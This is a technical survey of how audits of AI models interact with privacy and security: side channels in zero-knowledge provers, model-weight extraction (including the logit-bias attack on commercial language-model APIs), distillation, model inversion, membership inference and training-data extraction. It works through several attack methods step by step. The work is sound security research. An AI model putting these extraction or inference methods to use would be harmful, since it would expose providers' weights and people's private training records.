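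The salt has to stay secret. Websites commonly store the salts for their users' passwords next to the hashes, where the salts still stop an attacker from using one table of guesses against every user. But if the hospital published its salts, an attacker could still search for each record separately, at three seconds a record. Each record also needs its own salt. Otherwise, when the hospital revealed the salt to let an auditor check one record, the auditor could start guessing all the others.

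Weights need a salt for a different reason: anyone can download a public model. Suppose a company advertises a proprietary model and publishes a plain hash of its weights. A rival who suspects that it is really a public model can hash the public files and compare. A match would show that the company had renamed someone else's model. Checking a million public models, each in ten common number formats, would take only ten million hashes.

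A mismatch would prove very little, because the company could defeat the test by training the public model a little further or even saving it in an unusual format. Plain hashes can also reveal business information about models that nobody else has. If two products have the same published hash, they use the same model, and if a hash changes, the company has replaced or updated the model.

If the company adds a secret salt to its commitment, outsiders cannot test the commitment against public files. The company can also use a different salt for each product, so that nobody can tell which products share a model. But the salt would also hide the renamed model from people with a good reason to look for it, such as the public model's developer, who may want to enforce a licence. The company could settle such a dispute by showing an auditor the weights and the salt, or by proving in zero knowledge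 that its weights differ from the public ones.

### Watching the prover at work

A sound protocol with salted commitments can still leak while the prover's computer is running. In *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions* (2020), Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson studied this in Zcash and Monero, two anonymous currencies that use zero-knowledge proofs to hide who pays whom and how much.

The main attack by Tramèr and colleagues identified the recipient of a payment. Every Zcash wallet tried to decrypt every new transaction, but only the recipient's wallet succeeded, and it then did an extra calculation to check the payment. The attacker sent a user's computer a transaction, then immediately sent a network message that required a reply. If the payment was for that user, the reply came later because the wallet was still busy. In their conference slides, Tramèr and colleagues put this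 extra delay at about 1.5 milliseconds over a connection between London and Zürich. A Monero wallet fetched new transactions, processed them and then waited 60 seconds before fetching more, so a longer gap between its requests showed that it had a payment to process. These flaws were in how the wallets handled incoming payments, not in the proofs, and both projects fixed them in new releases.

The researchers also timed Zcash's prover. Stanford University's page on the work reports that the time needed to make a proof correlated strongly with the secret amount. Someone who could measure this time would learn something about the amount, even though the proof was zero-knowledge. The page adds that this may be hard to do remotely.

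Timing leaks often arise because software skips unnecessary work. zkSecurity illustrates this with a common method of raising a number to a secret power. The program goes through the binary digits of the power and does an extra multiplication for each 1. It does one extra multiplication for the power 8, written 1000, and four for 15, written 1111. The calculation for 15 takes longer, so the running time reveals something about the secret power.

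Newer software has shown similar timing differences. Zellic's *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation*, part of a security audit of the payment system Penumbra, reports that a proof took about 341 milliseconds for a payment of one unit and about 334 for a payment of zero. Zellic rated the likelihood of an attack as low, but thought the leak could matter if software starts a proof whenever a certain message arrives, because an outsider would then know when to start timing. Penumbra's developers acknowledged the finding but considered such attacks outside the threats they defend against.

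An attacker who can run a program on the prover's own machine may learn much more. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. In one attack that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, the attacker removes part of a shared software library from the cache, waits, and then times reading it again. A fast read shows that the prover used that part in the meantime. If the prover was looking something up in a table, the fast read indicates which part of the table it read, which depends on the secret.

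On average, the attack revealed between 46% and 50% of the input to Reinforced Concrete, a hash function that uses such a table. It revealed an average of between 1.6% and 3.2% of the input to Poseidon, a more popular hash function in proof systems, and up to 29% where Poseidon's built-in constants were very large or very small. Salts offer little protection because the attack observes the data while the prover is hashing it. Mukherjee and colleagues listed eight projects whose code might leak in this way, but did not carry out a complete attack on any system in use.

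The remedy is constant-time code, which performs the same operations whatever the secret is. In the tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, it made Poseidon only 7% to 16% slower. Many developers still don't use it. According to Jolt's documentation, for example, its prover is not constant-time, and someone who observes its timing, memory access or power use may learn about private inputs. Turning on zero knowledge does not change this. A formal proof that a protocol is zero-knowledge, like the one for FlashProve, would not rule out these leaks either, unless it also covered how the software runs.

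No one seems to have published a timing attack on a proof about an AI model. This is only weak evidence that such proofs are safe, because attackers have had few targets. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference as a product.

A provider that proves its answers on request would meet Zellic's condition, since each customer would know roughly when the prover started. The customer could also send thousands of chosen inputs and average out the noise in the timings. Whether the timings would reveal anything about the weights depends on the software. In many networks, a large share of the activations are zero for any given input. If a prover saved time on zeros, its running time would indicate how many there were, which depends on the weights as well as the input.

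The amount of memory a prover uses could reveal the length of a private prompt. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that zkGPT, a system for proving the answers of language models, needed 240.5 gigabytes of memory for a sequence of 64 tokens and 532.4 gigabytes for 256. Another user of the same machine could therefore estimate the prompt's length if they could see how much memory was in use. The provider could hide the length by padding every prompt to 256 tokens, but a 64-token prompt would then need more than twice as much memory.

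## Can a model's weights be rebuilt from the answers an audit certifies?

A zero-knowledge proof cannot prevent model extraction, which means recovering a model's weights, or a close copy of its behaviour, from its answers. The certified answers are part of the public statement, so extraction is just as easy with a perfect proof as without one.

A proof can help the attacker a little, because it shows that every answer came from the same committed weights and that nobody altered it afterwards. Without a proof, a provider could hinder copying by adding random noise to its scores or by switching models halfway through. To add noise to certified answers, a provider would have to include it in the computation it proves.

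### Three scores or about twenty decisions

Suppose a lender's model uses two facts about an applicant, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*.

An auditor asks for certified scores for three invented applicants. The applicant at (0, 0) scores 0.3. Both weights are multiplied by zero, so *b* = 0.3. The applicant at (1, 0) scores 0.8, so *w*₁ = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The applicant at (0, 1) scores −0.1, so *w*₂ = −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4, and the auditor now knows the whole model.

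A model with four facts and a constant has five unknown numbers, so the scores of five ordinary applicants are usually enough to recover them. A logistic regression converts the sum into a probability *p*, but anyone can undo this by calculating ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability of 0.71 comes from a sum of about 0.90. Rounding the scores also gives little protection. If the lender rounded the three scores above to two decimal places, the auditor would still know each weight to within 0.01.

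Decisions reveal much less than scores. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores at least zero and certifies only each decision. The auditor learns that the first two applicants were approved and the third was denied, but a huge range of models would give those same decisions.

She can keep asking, though. The lender approves (0, 0) and denies (0, 1), so the decision must change somewhere between them. By repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval, she can locate the change, at *x*₂ = 0.75, to within a thousandth in ten queries. The same search between (0, 1), which the lender denies, and (1, 1), which it approves, finds a change at *x*₁ = 0.2. The straight line through (0, 0.75) and (0.2, 1) separates approvals from denials, so after about 23 answers she can predict almost every decision. She cannot recover the scores, because a model with *w*₁ = 5, *w*₂ = −4 and *b*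 = 3 would make exactly the same decisions.

This search works only if the auditor can choose the applicants. If she receives decisions for a fixed list of people, she learns only that the line passes somewhere between those approved and those denied.

### Explanations as a shortcut

Lenders may also have to explain their decisions to customers, and an explanation can reveal a model faster than its decisions do. A common kind, the counterfactual, tells a rejected applicant what change would have led to approval. If the lender told the applicant at (0, 1) that she needed *x*₁ = 0.2, that single answer would reveal a point that took ten queries to find. If it instead described the nearest approved applicant in any direction, at about (0.12, 0.90), the explanation would reveal the entire line, because the shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle.

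*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, lists a method that uses counterfactuals to recover linear classifiers exactly from a few well-chosen queries, provided the counterfactuals are exact. Another attack recovers decision trees exactly, and in many settings it needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier method that did not use counterfactuals.

Other explanations use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For the two-fact model, the gradient is (0.5, −0.4) for every applicant, so a single explanation contains both weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves that an equivalent of a network with *d* inputs and one hidden layer of *h* neurons can be rebuilt from a number of gradients roughly proportional to *h* log *h*. With scores alone, the number of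 queries must grow at least in proportion to *d* × *h*.

Milli and colleagues trained copies to match the original model's outputs and gradients. For a small image network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For the same type of network trained on small colour photographs, it took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do to make them easier to read, made practically no difference. The advantage shrank to about tenfold for two larger image networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, where the target was only 75% accuracy. Gradients therefore pose the greatest risk to small models, including many that lenders use.

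### Neural networks

The three-score method fails for neural networks because they are not linear overall, but many are linear in pieces. In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If an attacker moves the input along a straight line, the score follows straight segments, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. The change in slope at a bend reveals that neuron's weights, up to an overall multiple and a sign that the attacker has to find separately. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate what the second layer receives and repeat the method there.

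Small errors build up from layer to layer. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), earlier attacks had failed in practice to recover weights beyond the third layer, even with access to exact scores. The paper's improved methods reached deeper layers of trained networks but still could not recover some of the weights there.

Extraction from labels alone is harder, because the attacker sees only the winning class, such as "shirt" or "shoe". But the boundary between two classes also bends where a neuron switches. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, collect many of these bends, work out which ones belong to the same neuron, and calculate its weights from the group. They then find the sign without further queries by comparing the directions of the class boundary on either side of each bend.

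Ito and colleagues' attack was the first to extract trained deep networks from labels alone, without any inside information. The networks had 784 inputs, four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and 10 outputs. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies gave the same labels as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, but these were random noise rather than pictures.

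The attack needed about 5.3 billion queries for each four-layer network and 106 billion for each six-layer one. The networks have only about 14,000 parameters each, so even the four-layer attacks used nearly 400,000 queries per parameter. At a thousand answers a second, collecting the answers would take about two months for a four-layer network and more than three years for a six-layer one.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovers parts of larger networks from labels alone. It recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from the 1990s, in under 13 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. An earlier attack on the same layers used exact scores and needed about 164 million queries, so hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by about 13. In a plain network with layers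 of 64 neurons, the 2026 attack recovered the weights of the first two layers, apart from their signs, and of 26 neurons in the third.

These attacks depend on favourable conditions. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the target is a fully connected ReLU network that computes with high precision. Most proofs about models make the architecture public anyway, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know it. A real service is better protected when it doesn't meet the other conditions. For example, a lender can reject an application with a negative income, and a language model accepts only tokens.

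### The last layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to recover one layer of commercial language models. To choose the next token, a language model first computes a hidden vector, a list of *h* numbers. It then multiplies this vector by a matrix with a row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, the hidden width. In one of the LLaMA models, for example, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and *h* is 4,096.

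Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a hidden width of one, so its matrix is a single column, here (2, 1, −1). The model multiplies this column by a hidden number to score the tokens. A hidden number of 3 gives the scores (6, 3, −3), and 0.5 gives (1, 0.5, −0.5). The scores are always in the ratio 2 : 1 : −1, so anyone who collected a few sets of them would realise that a single hidden number produced each set and would know the column except for its scale. The scale stays unknown because the column (4, 2, −2) with hidden numbers half as large would give the same scores.

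With a hidden width of 4,096, the lists of scores from the first 4,096 varied prompts will normally be linearly independent. Each later list is a linear combination of earlier ones, so the attacker can find the hidden width by counting the independent lists. The same lists give the attacker *WG*, where *W* is the model's last-layer matrix and *G* is an unknown invertible *h* × *h* matrix. A model that used *WG* as its last layer and multiplied its hidden vectors by the inverse of *G* would produce identical scores, so the attacker cannot determine *G* from the scores.

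Commercial services limited which scores customers could see. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The attackers used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token. They could then recover four scores per query by subtracting the bias and comparing each token with the reference.

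The costs for the five OpenAI models that Carlini and colleagues tested were:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

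OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. With OpenAI's permission, the team carried out the full recovery only on ada and babbage, then deleted the data. The interfaces to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 were vulnerable to the same attack. Before the team published it, both companies changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

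One remedy Carlini and colleagues suggest is to forbid customers from using the bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same query, because having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Removing the log-probabilities but keeping the bias would not stop the attack, because the attacker could adjust the biases until the model output a different token, and recover each score in about 3.7 queries on average.

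The stolen layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it would be about 131 million numbers, or roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical harm from losing this one. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how to recover the weights of attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, but only in a simplified setting. Its impact statement describes that setting as having no immediate implications.

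An audit could still make the attack easier. If an auditor demanded certified scores for the whole vocabulary on 5,000 varied prompts, the answers would reveal the last layer of a model with a hidden width of 4,096, without the bias trick. Certifying only the chosen token at each step reveals far less, and certifying the probabilities of a few top tokens falls somewhere in between. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that when a service publishes properly normalised probabilities for the top tokens, an observer's uncertainty is limited to the probability left over for the hidden ones. If the probabilities of the five visible tokens add up to 98%, the observer is missing only how the other 2% is divided.

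### Copying behaviour without the weights

A rival may not need the weights. It can instead use distillation, which means sending the model many prompts and training its own model on the answers. The copy can have a different architecture and different weights, as long as it performs well on the tasks the rival cares about. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) therefore treats distillation and parameter recovery as separate methods.

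Distillation is a more immediate threat to frontier models than weight recovery. Published attacks that recover whole networks from labels alone have reached about 14,000 parameters, while Llama 4 Maverick, which Anthropic used to test FlashProve, has nearly 30 million times as many. Those attacks also rely on features that language models lack, such as inputs that the attacker can change by tiny amounts. Distillation works with the ordinary text that a service sends to every customer, so a provider can't withhold that text and still offer the service.

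A distilled copy may be less exact than an extracted one. Distillation usually aims for what researchers call accuracy, where the copy does as well as the original on some set of tasks, rather than fidelity, where it gives the same outputs on every input, including the original's mistakes. But a rough copy can still help someone attack the original. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes early work in which attackers trained a substitute for an image classifier and used it to design inputs that also fooled the original.

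Hiding scores protects less against distillation than against weight recovery. *Identified-Set Geometry* evaluates how well a copy acquires skills separately from how well it recovers probabilities, because a copy that matches the probabilities more closely is not always better at the task. A provider may therefore make its exact probabilities hard to recover without preventing a rival from copying the model's skills.

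A certified benchmark adds little to this risk for a model already on sale, since a rival can buy far more answers than any audit would publish. It can add more for an unreleased model, because the audit's answers may be the only ones outsiders ever see. If an evaluator published the model's full answers to dangerous or unusually difficult questions, rivals would get training data they could not buy. Publishing only the certified score avoids this.

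A provider also has trouble recognising an attempt to copy its model. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query in such an attack may look plausible on its own, so the provider has to look for patterns across many requests. A thorough audit also involves many varied questions, so it could easily trigger such a detector. Any limit on the number of queries would have to allow for this.

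### Auditing by comparison

An auditor who only wants to measure unfairness doesn't need to see individual decisions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes that the auditor submit one person from each protected group and receive only the difference between their outcomes. With two groups, the answer is +1 if the model approves only the first person, −1 if only the second, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both.

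The average of these answers equals the gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 80% of men and 60% of women, and the auditor pairs men with women at random. In 100 pairs, she expects the model to approve only the man in 32, only the woman in 12, and to treat both alike in the other 56. The average is (32 − 12)/100 = 0.20, which is the difference between 80% and 60%. Ajarra and Basu prove that the expected average is the same however the auditor matches people, as long as each group is represented correctly.

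Their auditor also saves queries. It starts with a set of possible rules for how the model treats pairs, and draws pairs from a pool of people. If all the remaining rules predict the same answer for a pair, it skips that pair. Otherwise it queries the model and discards the rules that predicted the wrong answer. At the end, it uses one of the remaining rules to calculate the gap and show where it is largest, such as among applicants with particular incomes.

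Ajarra and Basu tested the method on three small public datasets covering criminal reoffending, credit and students' results. After 1,000 queries, its estimate of the gap was generally much closer to the truth than the estimates from two simpler audits. One estimated approval rates directly from individual decisions. The other tried to reconstruct the model first, and it sometimes had no error because it had identified the model exactly, which a lender would want to avoid.

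Ajarra and Basu measure leakage by counting how many candidate models remain possible after an audit. If an audit reduces 1,000 candidates to 20, it has leaked log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits, of information on the model's identity. In their experiments, comparisons exposed substantially fewer individual decisions than the reconstruction audit. They also compared their method with an existing fairness audit, tracking how closely an attacker's surrogate matched the real model as more decisions became visible. They conclude that comparisons can measure fairness with less exposure, but they present the surrogate's fidelity and the number of exposed labels only as graphs. The size of the advantage for a real credit model is still unknown.

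Comparisons reveal more than they seem to, because an answer of +1 or −1 shows both people's outcomes. In the lending example, this happens in 44 of every 100 pairs, so the auditor learns 88 of the 200 decisions for certain. When the answer is 0, she can guess that the lender approved both people and be right 86% of the time, because approvals are common.

An auditor who could choose the pairs freely would do much better. Once a +1 has shown that the model approves a certain man, she can pair him with any woman she likes. An answer of 0 then means the model approves the woman, and +1 means it denies her. Each comparison reveals an individual decision, so she can use the halving search to find the boundary for women. Ajarra and Basu acknowledge a related problem with some simple linear models, where pairing each input with its exact opposite reveals the whole classifier. Their theoretical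 advantage over reconstruction therefore depends on restricting which pairs are allowed. In their method, the auditor must fix how pairs are drawn before the audit starts, and can then choose only which of the drawn pairs to submit.

They also prove that it is computationally hard, in the worst case, to find a small set of comparisons that would identify any model on a given list. This offers a lender little reassurance, because an attacker doesn't need the smallest set and may be satisfied with an approximate copy. The proof also uses pairs in which the first person is always approved, so each comparison reveals exactly what an ordinary query would, the model's decision on the second person. The same argument would therefore show that ordinary queries are hard to choose well, yet they are enough to extract a simple credit model.

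A cryptographic proof of the overall gap, like the one Uddin and colleagues built for mortgages, can hide every individual decision. Comparison queries need no cryptography, and they let the auditor explore where the gap arises without choosing every question in advance. However, a lender could lie about the answers. It could allay that suspicion by committing to its model and proving each comparison in zero knowledge, but the auditor would still learn both outcomes whenever they differed.

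## What can be learned about training data from a model under audit?

A model's answers can reveal its weights and also information about the people in its training data. Model inversion uses a model to infer unknown facts about a person, or to construct a typical member of a class. Membership inference tests whether the developer trained on a record the attacker already has. Training data extraction makes a language model repeat passages of its training text. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't protect against these attacks, or against model extraction, if it makes the necessary answers public.

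### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker knows a model's answer and perhaps part of the input. The attacker then looks for the missing input that best explains the answer, taking into account how common each possibility is.

Suppose a model recommends a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and genotype. For one patient, it would recommend 5 milligrams a day if she had genotype A and 3 if she had genotype B. The attacker knows she takes 3. In the population, 80% of people have A, but only 3% of them need such a low dose, compared with 30% of people with B. Among 1,000 similar patients, 84 would take 3 milligrams, 24 of them with A and 60 with B. The chance that she has B is therefore 60 in 84, or 71%.

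In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues used a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, to infer patients' genetic markers from their doses and basic demographic details. This was a privacy problem, but only partly a leak of training data. The link between genotype and dose is a medical fact, so a similar inference would work on a patient whose record was not in the training data.

In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues attacked face recognition models. They chose the name of a person a model could recognise, then adjusted the pixels of an image until the model gave that name a high confidence score. People who saw the resulting image could often pick the right person out of a line-up.

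The image was still a blend rather than a training photograph. Many different images can get a high confidence score from a model, and the search tends to find features that a person's photographs share. If someone wore glasses in half of her photographs, the result might show faint glasses that appear in no real photograph. The blend was recognisable because each class in the model was a single person. If the class were "patients with pneumonia", the same search would produce a blurred chest X-ray that matched no individual patient.

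### Rebuilding records from weights

An attacker who has the weights can sometimes recover an actual training record. In 2022 Balle, Cherubin and Hayes studied an attacker who knows every training record except one. For a simple model like the mortgage lender's, this attacker can calculate the missing record exactly.

In a logistic regression, an applicant's error is the predicted probability of approval minus the actual outcome (1 for approved, 0 for denied). The method works because, once the model is fully trained, the errors of all the training applicants add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by income, by loan amount or by any other fact in the model. Suppose the attacker knows 999 of the applicants, and their errors add up to −0.2, while their errors multiplied by income, in thousands of dollars, add up to −16. The missing applicant must then have an error of 0.2 and an error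 times income of 16, so her income is 16/0.2 = 80, or $80,000. The attacker can find her other details in the same way. Because her error is positive, he also knows that the lender turned her down.

Few attackers know 999 records out of 1,000. Haim and colleagues, also in 2022, demonstrated an attack that doesn't require this knowledge, on small neural networks that sort images into two classes. After long training, the weights of such a network are approximately a weighted sum of contributions from individual training images. They searched for a set of images whose contributions would add up to the actual weights, and found recognisable copies of some training images. The networks had learned from only a few hundred images, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on billions. Keeping the weights secret blocks both attacks, unless the model is small enough that the attacker can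 first recover them from its scores.

### Membership inference

Knowing that a person's record was in the training data can reveal sensitive information even to an attacker who already has the whole record. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from a blood test whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone whose record helped train the model has cancer, so an attacker who confirms that a person's record was used learns their diagnosis.

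Models are often slightly more confident about records from their training data. High confidence alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data, because some records are easy for any model. The likelihood-ratio test corrects for this by estimating how confident a model would be about the record with and without training on it.

To test whether a hospital's model was trained on a particular X-ray, an attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the hospital's model, on similar data. He includes the X-ray in the training data for half of them. He records each model's confidence *p* in the correct diagnosis and converts it to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve. Suppose the converted values average 3 for the models that saw the X-ray and 2 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The hospital's model gives a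 confidence of 97%, which converts to about 3.5. This is one standard deviation above the first average and three above the second. This value is therefore *e*⁴, or about 55, times as likely if the hospital trained on the X-ray than if it did not.

The attacker needs only one answer from the hospital's model. Most of the computation goes into training the shadow models. LiRA, the best-known version of the test, may use 256 of them, while newer methods need only one or two. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models without training anything, using a third public model for comparison. Their attack had an AUC of 0.61 on one and 0.65 on the other. AUC is the chance that an attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The members and non-members came from different datasets, so differences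 between the datasets may have affected the results.

### How much a hit means

Suppose an attack correctly flags 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. If the attacker tests 1,000 of each, the attack flags 100 members and 10 non-members, so 100 of the 110 flags, or 91%, are correct.

Now suppose only one candidate in a hundred is a member. Among 10,000 candidates, the attack flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. A hit is right only 10 times in 109, or 9% of the time. In general, if π is the share of candidates who are members, the chance that a hit is right is

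π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR is the share of members the attack flags and FPR is the share of non-members it flags. Even the X-ray result above, with its ratio of 55, would leave only a 36% chance of membership if one candidate in a hundred were a member.

Published evaluations of membership inference attacks usually assume that half the candidate records were in the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) repeated such tests on well-trained image and purchase-record models, with at most 10% of the candidates drawn from the training data. The attacker also had to set the threshold using shadow models, since a real attacker would not normally have the target's training data. Under these conditions, the attack's positive results often went from near-perfect reliability to much lower reliability.

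The right base rate depends on who is testing the model. Someone testing random names against a hospital's model should expect most hits to be false alarms. A photographer who knows that a developer copied the website where her pictures appeared starts with a much higher probability that they were in the training data, so the same hit is stronger evidence for her.

### Language models

Large language models usually see each passage only once or a few times among billions of others, which makes membership harder to detect. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to test LiRA properly. When each model made a single pass over an amount of text suited to its size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The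 AUC for the largest model was 0.553.

Repeating the training data increased the leak. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data.

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they compared text from before a model's training cut-off with text from after it. Hayes and colleagues point out that this makes the results unreliable. An attack could succeed by recognising newer topics and vocabulary without learning anything about the training data.

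Fine-tuning, where a company trains an existing model further on its own smaller dataset, can leak much more. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compared a fine-tuned GPT-2 with the original model. Where the fine-tuned model predicted the wrong word, they checked whether fine-tuning had still raised the probability of the correct one. The attack identified 66.3% of the texts used in fine-tuning while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. The best earlier method identified 17.5% at the same error rate. If one candidate text in a hundred had been used in fine-tuning, about 40% of the texts the attack flagged would be correct identifications.

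Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one record, reduces this leak. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that such training substantially lowered the AUC of several attacks on fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen-3-0.6B.

### Does access to the weights help?

Access to the weights helps an attacker much less with membership inference than with reconstructing records. Jebreel and Sánchez note that white-box attacks bring at most marginal gains, because the strongest signal is how well the model predicts the record, which an outsider can calculate from the model's output probabilities. An audit that certifies the probability of each word in a passage therefore gives an attacker most of what they need for membership inference.

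Hiding a model's word probabilities makes it harder, but not impossible, to infer whether a text was in its training data. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, estimate the probabilities by asking a model for many continuations and counting how often each word appears. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a simpler attack that gives the model the start of a passage and measures how much its continuations overlap with the rest. On several benchmarks, this attack matched or beat attacks that had access to the model's internals, although it was less effective on GPT-4o than on older models.

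### Memorised text

Extraction is more serious than membership inference because the attacker can obtain text they did not already have. In the usual test, a researcher gives a model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on the open model Pythia-12B, using 10,000 messages from the public Enron email collection. The researchers supplied 50 tokens and checked for the next 50. When the model always output its most likely token, it reproduced the continuation in 4.9% of cases.

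A chatbot chooses tokens partly at random, so an attacker who fails to extract a passage once may succeed by trying again. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A passage with a 1% chance per attempt has a 90% chance of appearing within 230 attempts. Melis and colleagues found that 6.8% of the passages had more than a 1% chance per attempt, although only 2% appeared on a single random attempt.

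A passage can be easy to identify as training data without being easy to extract. In a study by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be training data were in fact training data. They estimated that an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of the 713. A developer's model may therefore pass an extraction test but fail a membership test.

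Unusual text is at greater risk. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, reports that models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text. Clinical notes contain many such sequences.

A model can output real personal information without having seen it in training, for example by inventing a phone number that happens to exist. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, call such matches phantoms and measure them with a control group. They randomly split a dataset in half, fine-tuned a model on one half and had it generate synthetic records, which organisations sometimes release in place of real ones. For a financial dataset, the synthetic records contained 763 pieces of personal information that each belonged to a single record in the original data. Of these, 492 matched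 records in the training half and 271 matched records in the half the model had not seen. Chance would produce roughly as many matches in each half, so only about 221 of the 492 (492 minus 271) are evidence of a leak.

Amin and colleagues also used matching strings of words to infer membership from the synthetic text, without access to the model. On the financial data, the AUC was 0.63 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.52, not significantly better than guessing, after differentially private fine-tuning. But on another dataset, an older test that used planted records had an AUC of 0.56 with or without private training.

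Asking a model to remove personal details was less dependable. When the researchers told a commercial model to rewrite job postings without those details, 121 pieces of personal information still matched, 116 from the rewritten postings and 5 from the control group.

### When a privacy audit exposes people

An average AUC can hide large differences between people. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random selections of patients from each of seven medical datasets and calculated an AUC for each patient. On average, the attack was often little better than guessing, but it was nearly perfect for a few patients. On a dataset of skin photographs, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from none for the smallest model to about one in ten for a much larger one.

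Some groups were more exposed than others. In one set of emergency-department records, Black patients' share of the most vulnerable 1% of records was 31% higher than their share of the whole dataset. For patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, it was 126% higher.

An auditor therefore has good reason to score every record. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) describes a way to do this during training. A record's gradient is the direction and strength of its pull on the model's weights. For a model with one weight, the score is the square of the record's gradient divided by a small constant plus the sum of the squares of all the other records' gradients. Suppose four records have a gradient of 1, a fifth has a gradient of 10, and the constant is 1.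 The fifth record scores 100/5 = 20, and each of the others scores 1/104, or about 0.01. Each record's scores add up over the training steps, and a higher total raises the upper limit on how much the finished model can reveal about that record. In the paper's experiments, the scores strongly predicted which text an attacker could extract.

Such scores help a developer find records to remove or protect, but publishing them would show an attacker whom to target. If the audit scores only training records, the published scores would also reveal who is in the training data. They may also point to the wrong people. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the set of records LiRA flags as vulnerable at very low false-positive rates changes considerably when the developer retrains the model, although rankings by likelihood ratio are more stable. A public report could instead give the number of patients who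 score above a threshold, while the developer keeps the individual scores.

Making an audit easy to check can conflict with protecting the people whose records it uses. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a finished model by comparing records known to be in its training data with records known not to be. Differences between the two sets can look like leakage, as in the studies that compared older text with newer text. Cebere and colleagues correct for this by estimating how easily someone could guess membership from the records alone. They recommend publishing the audit data and the estimates so that sceptics can challenge the correction. Publishing the data is harmless if the training records are Wikipedia articles, but if they are hospital records, it would reveal the information the audit is meant to protect.

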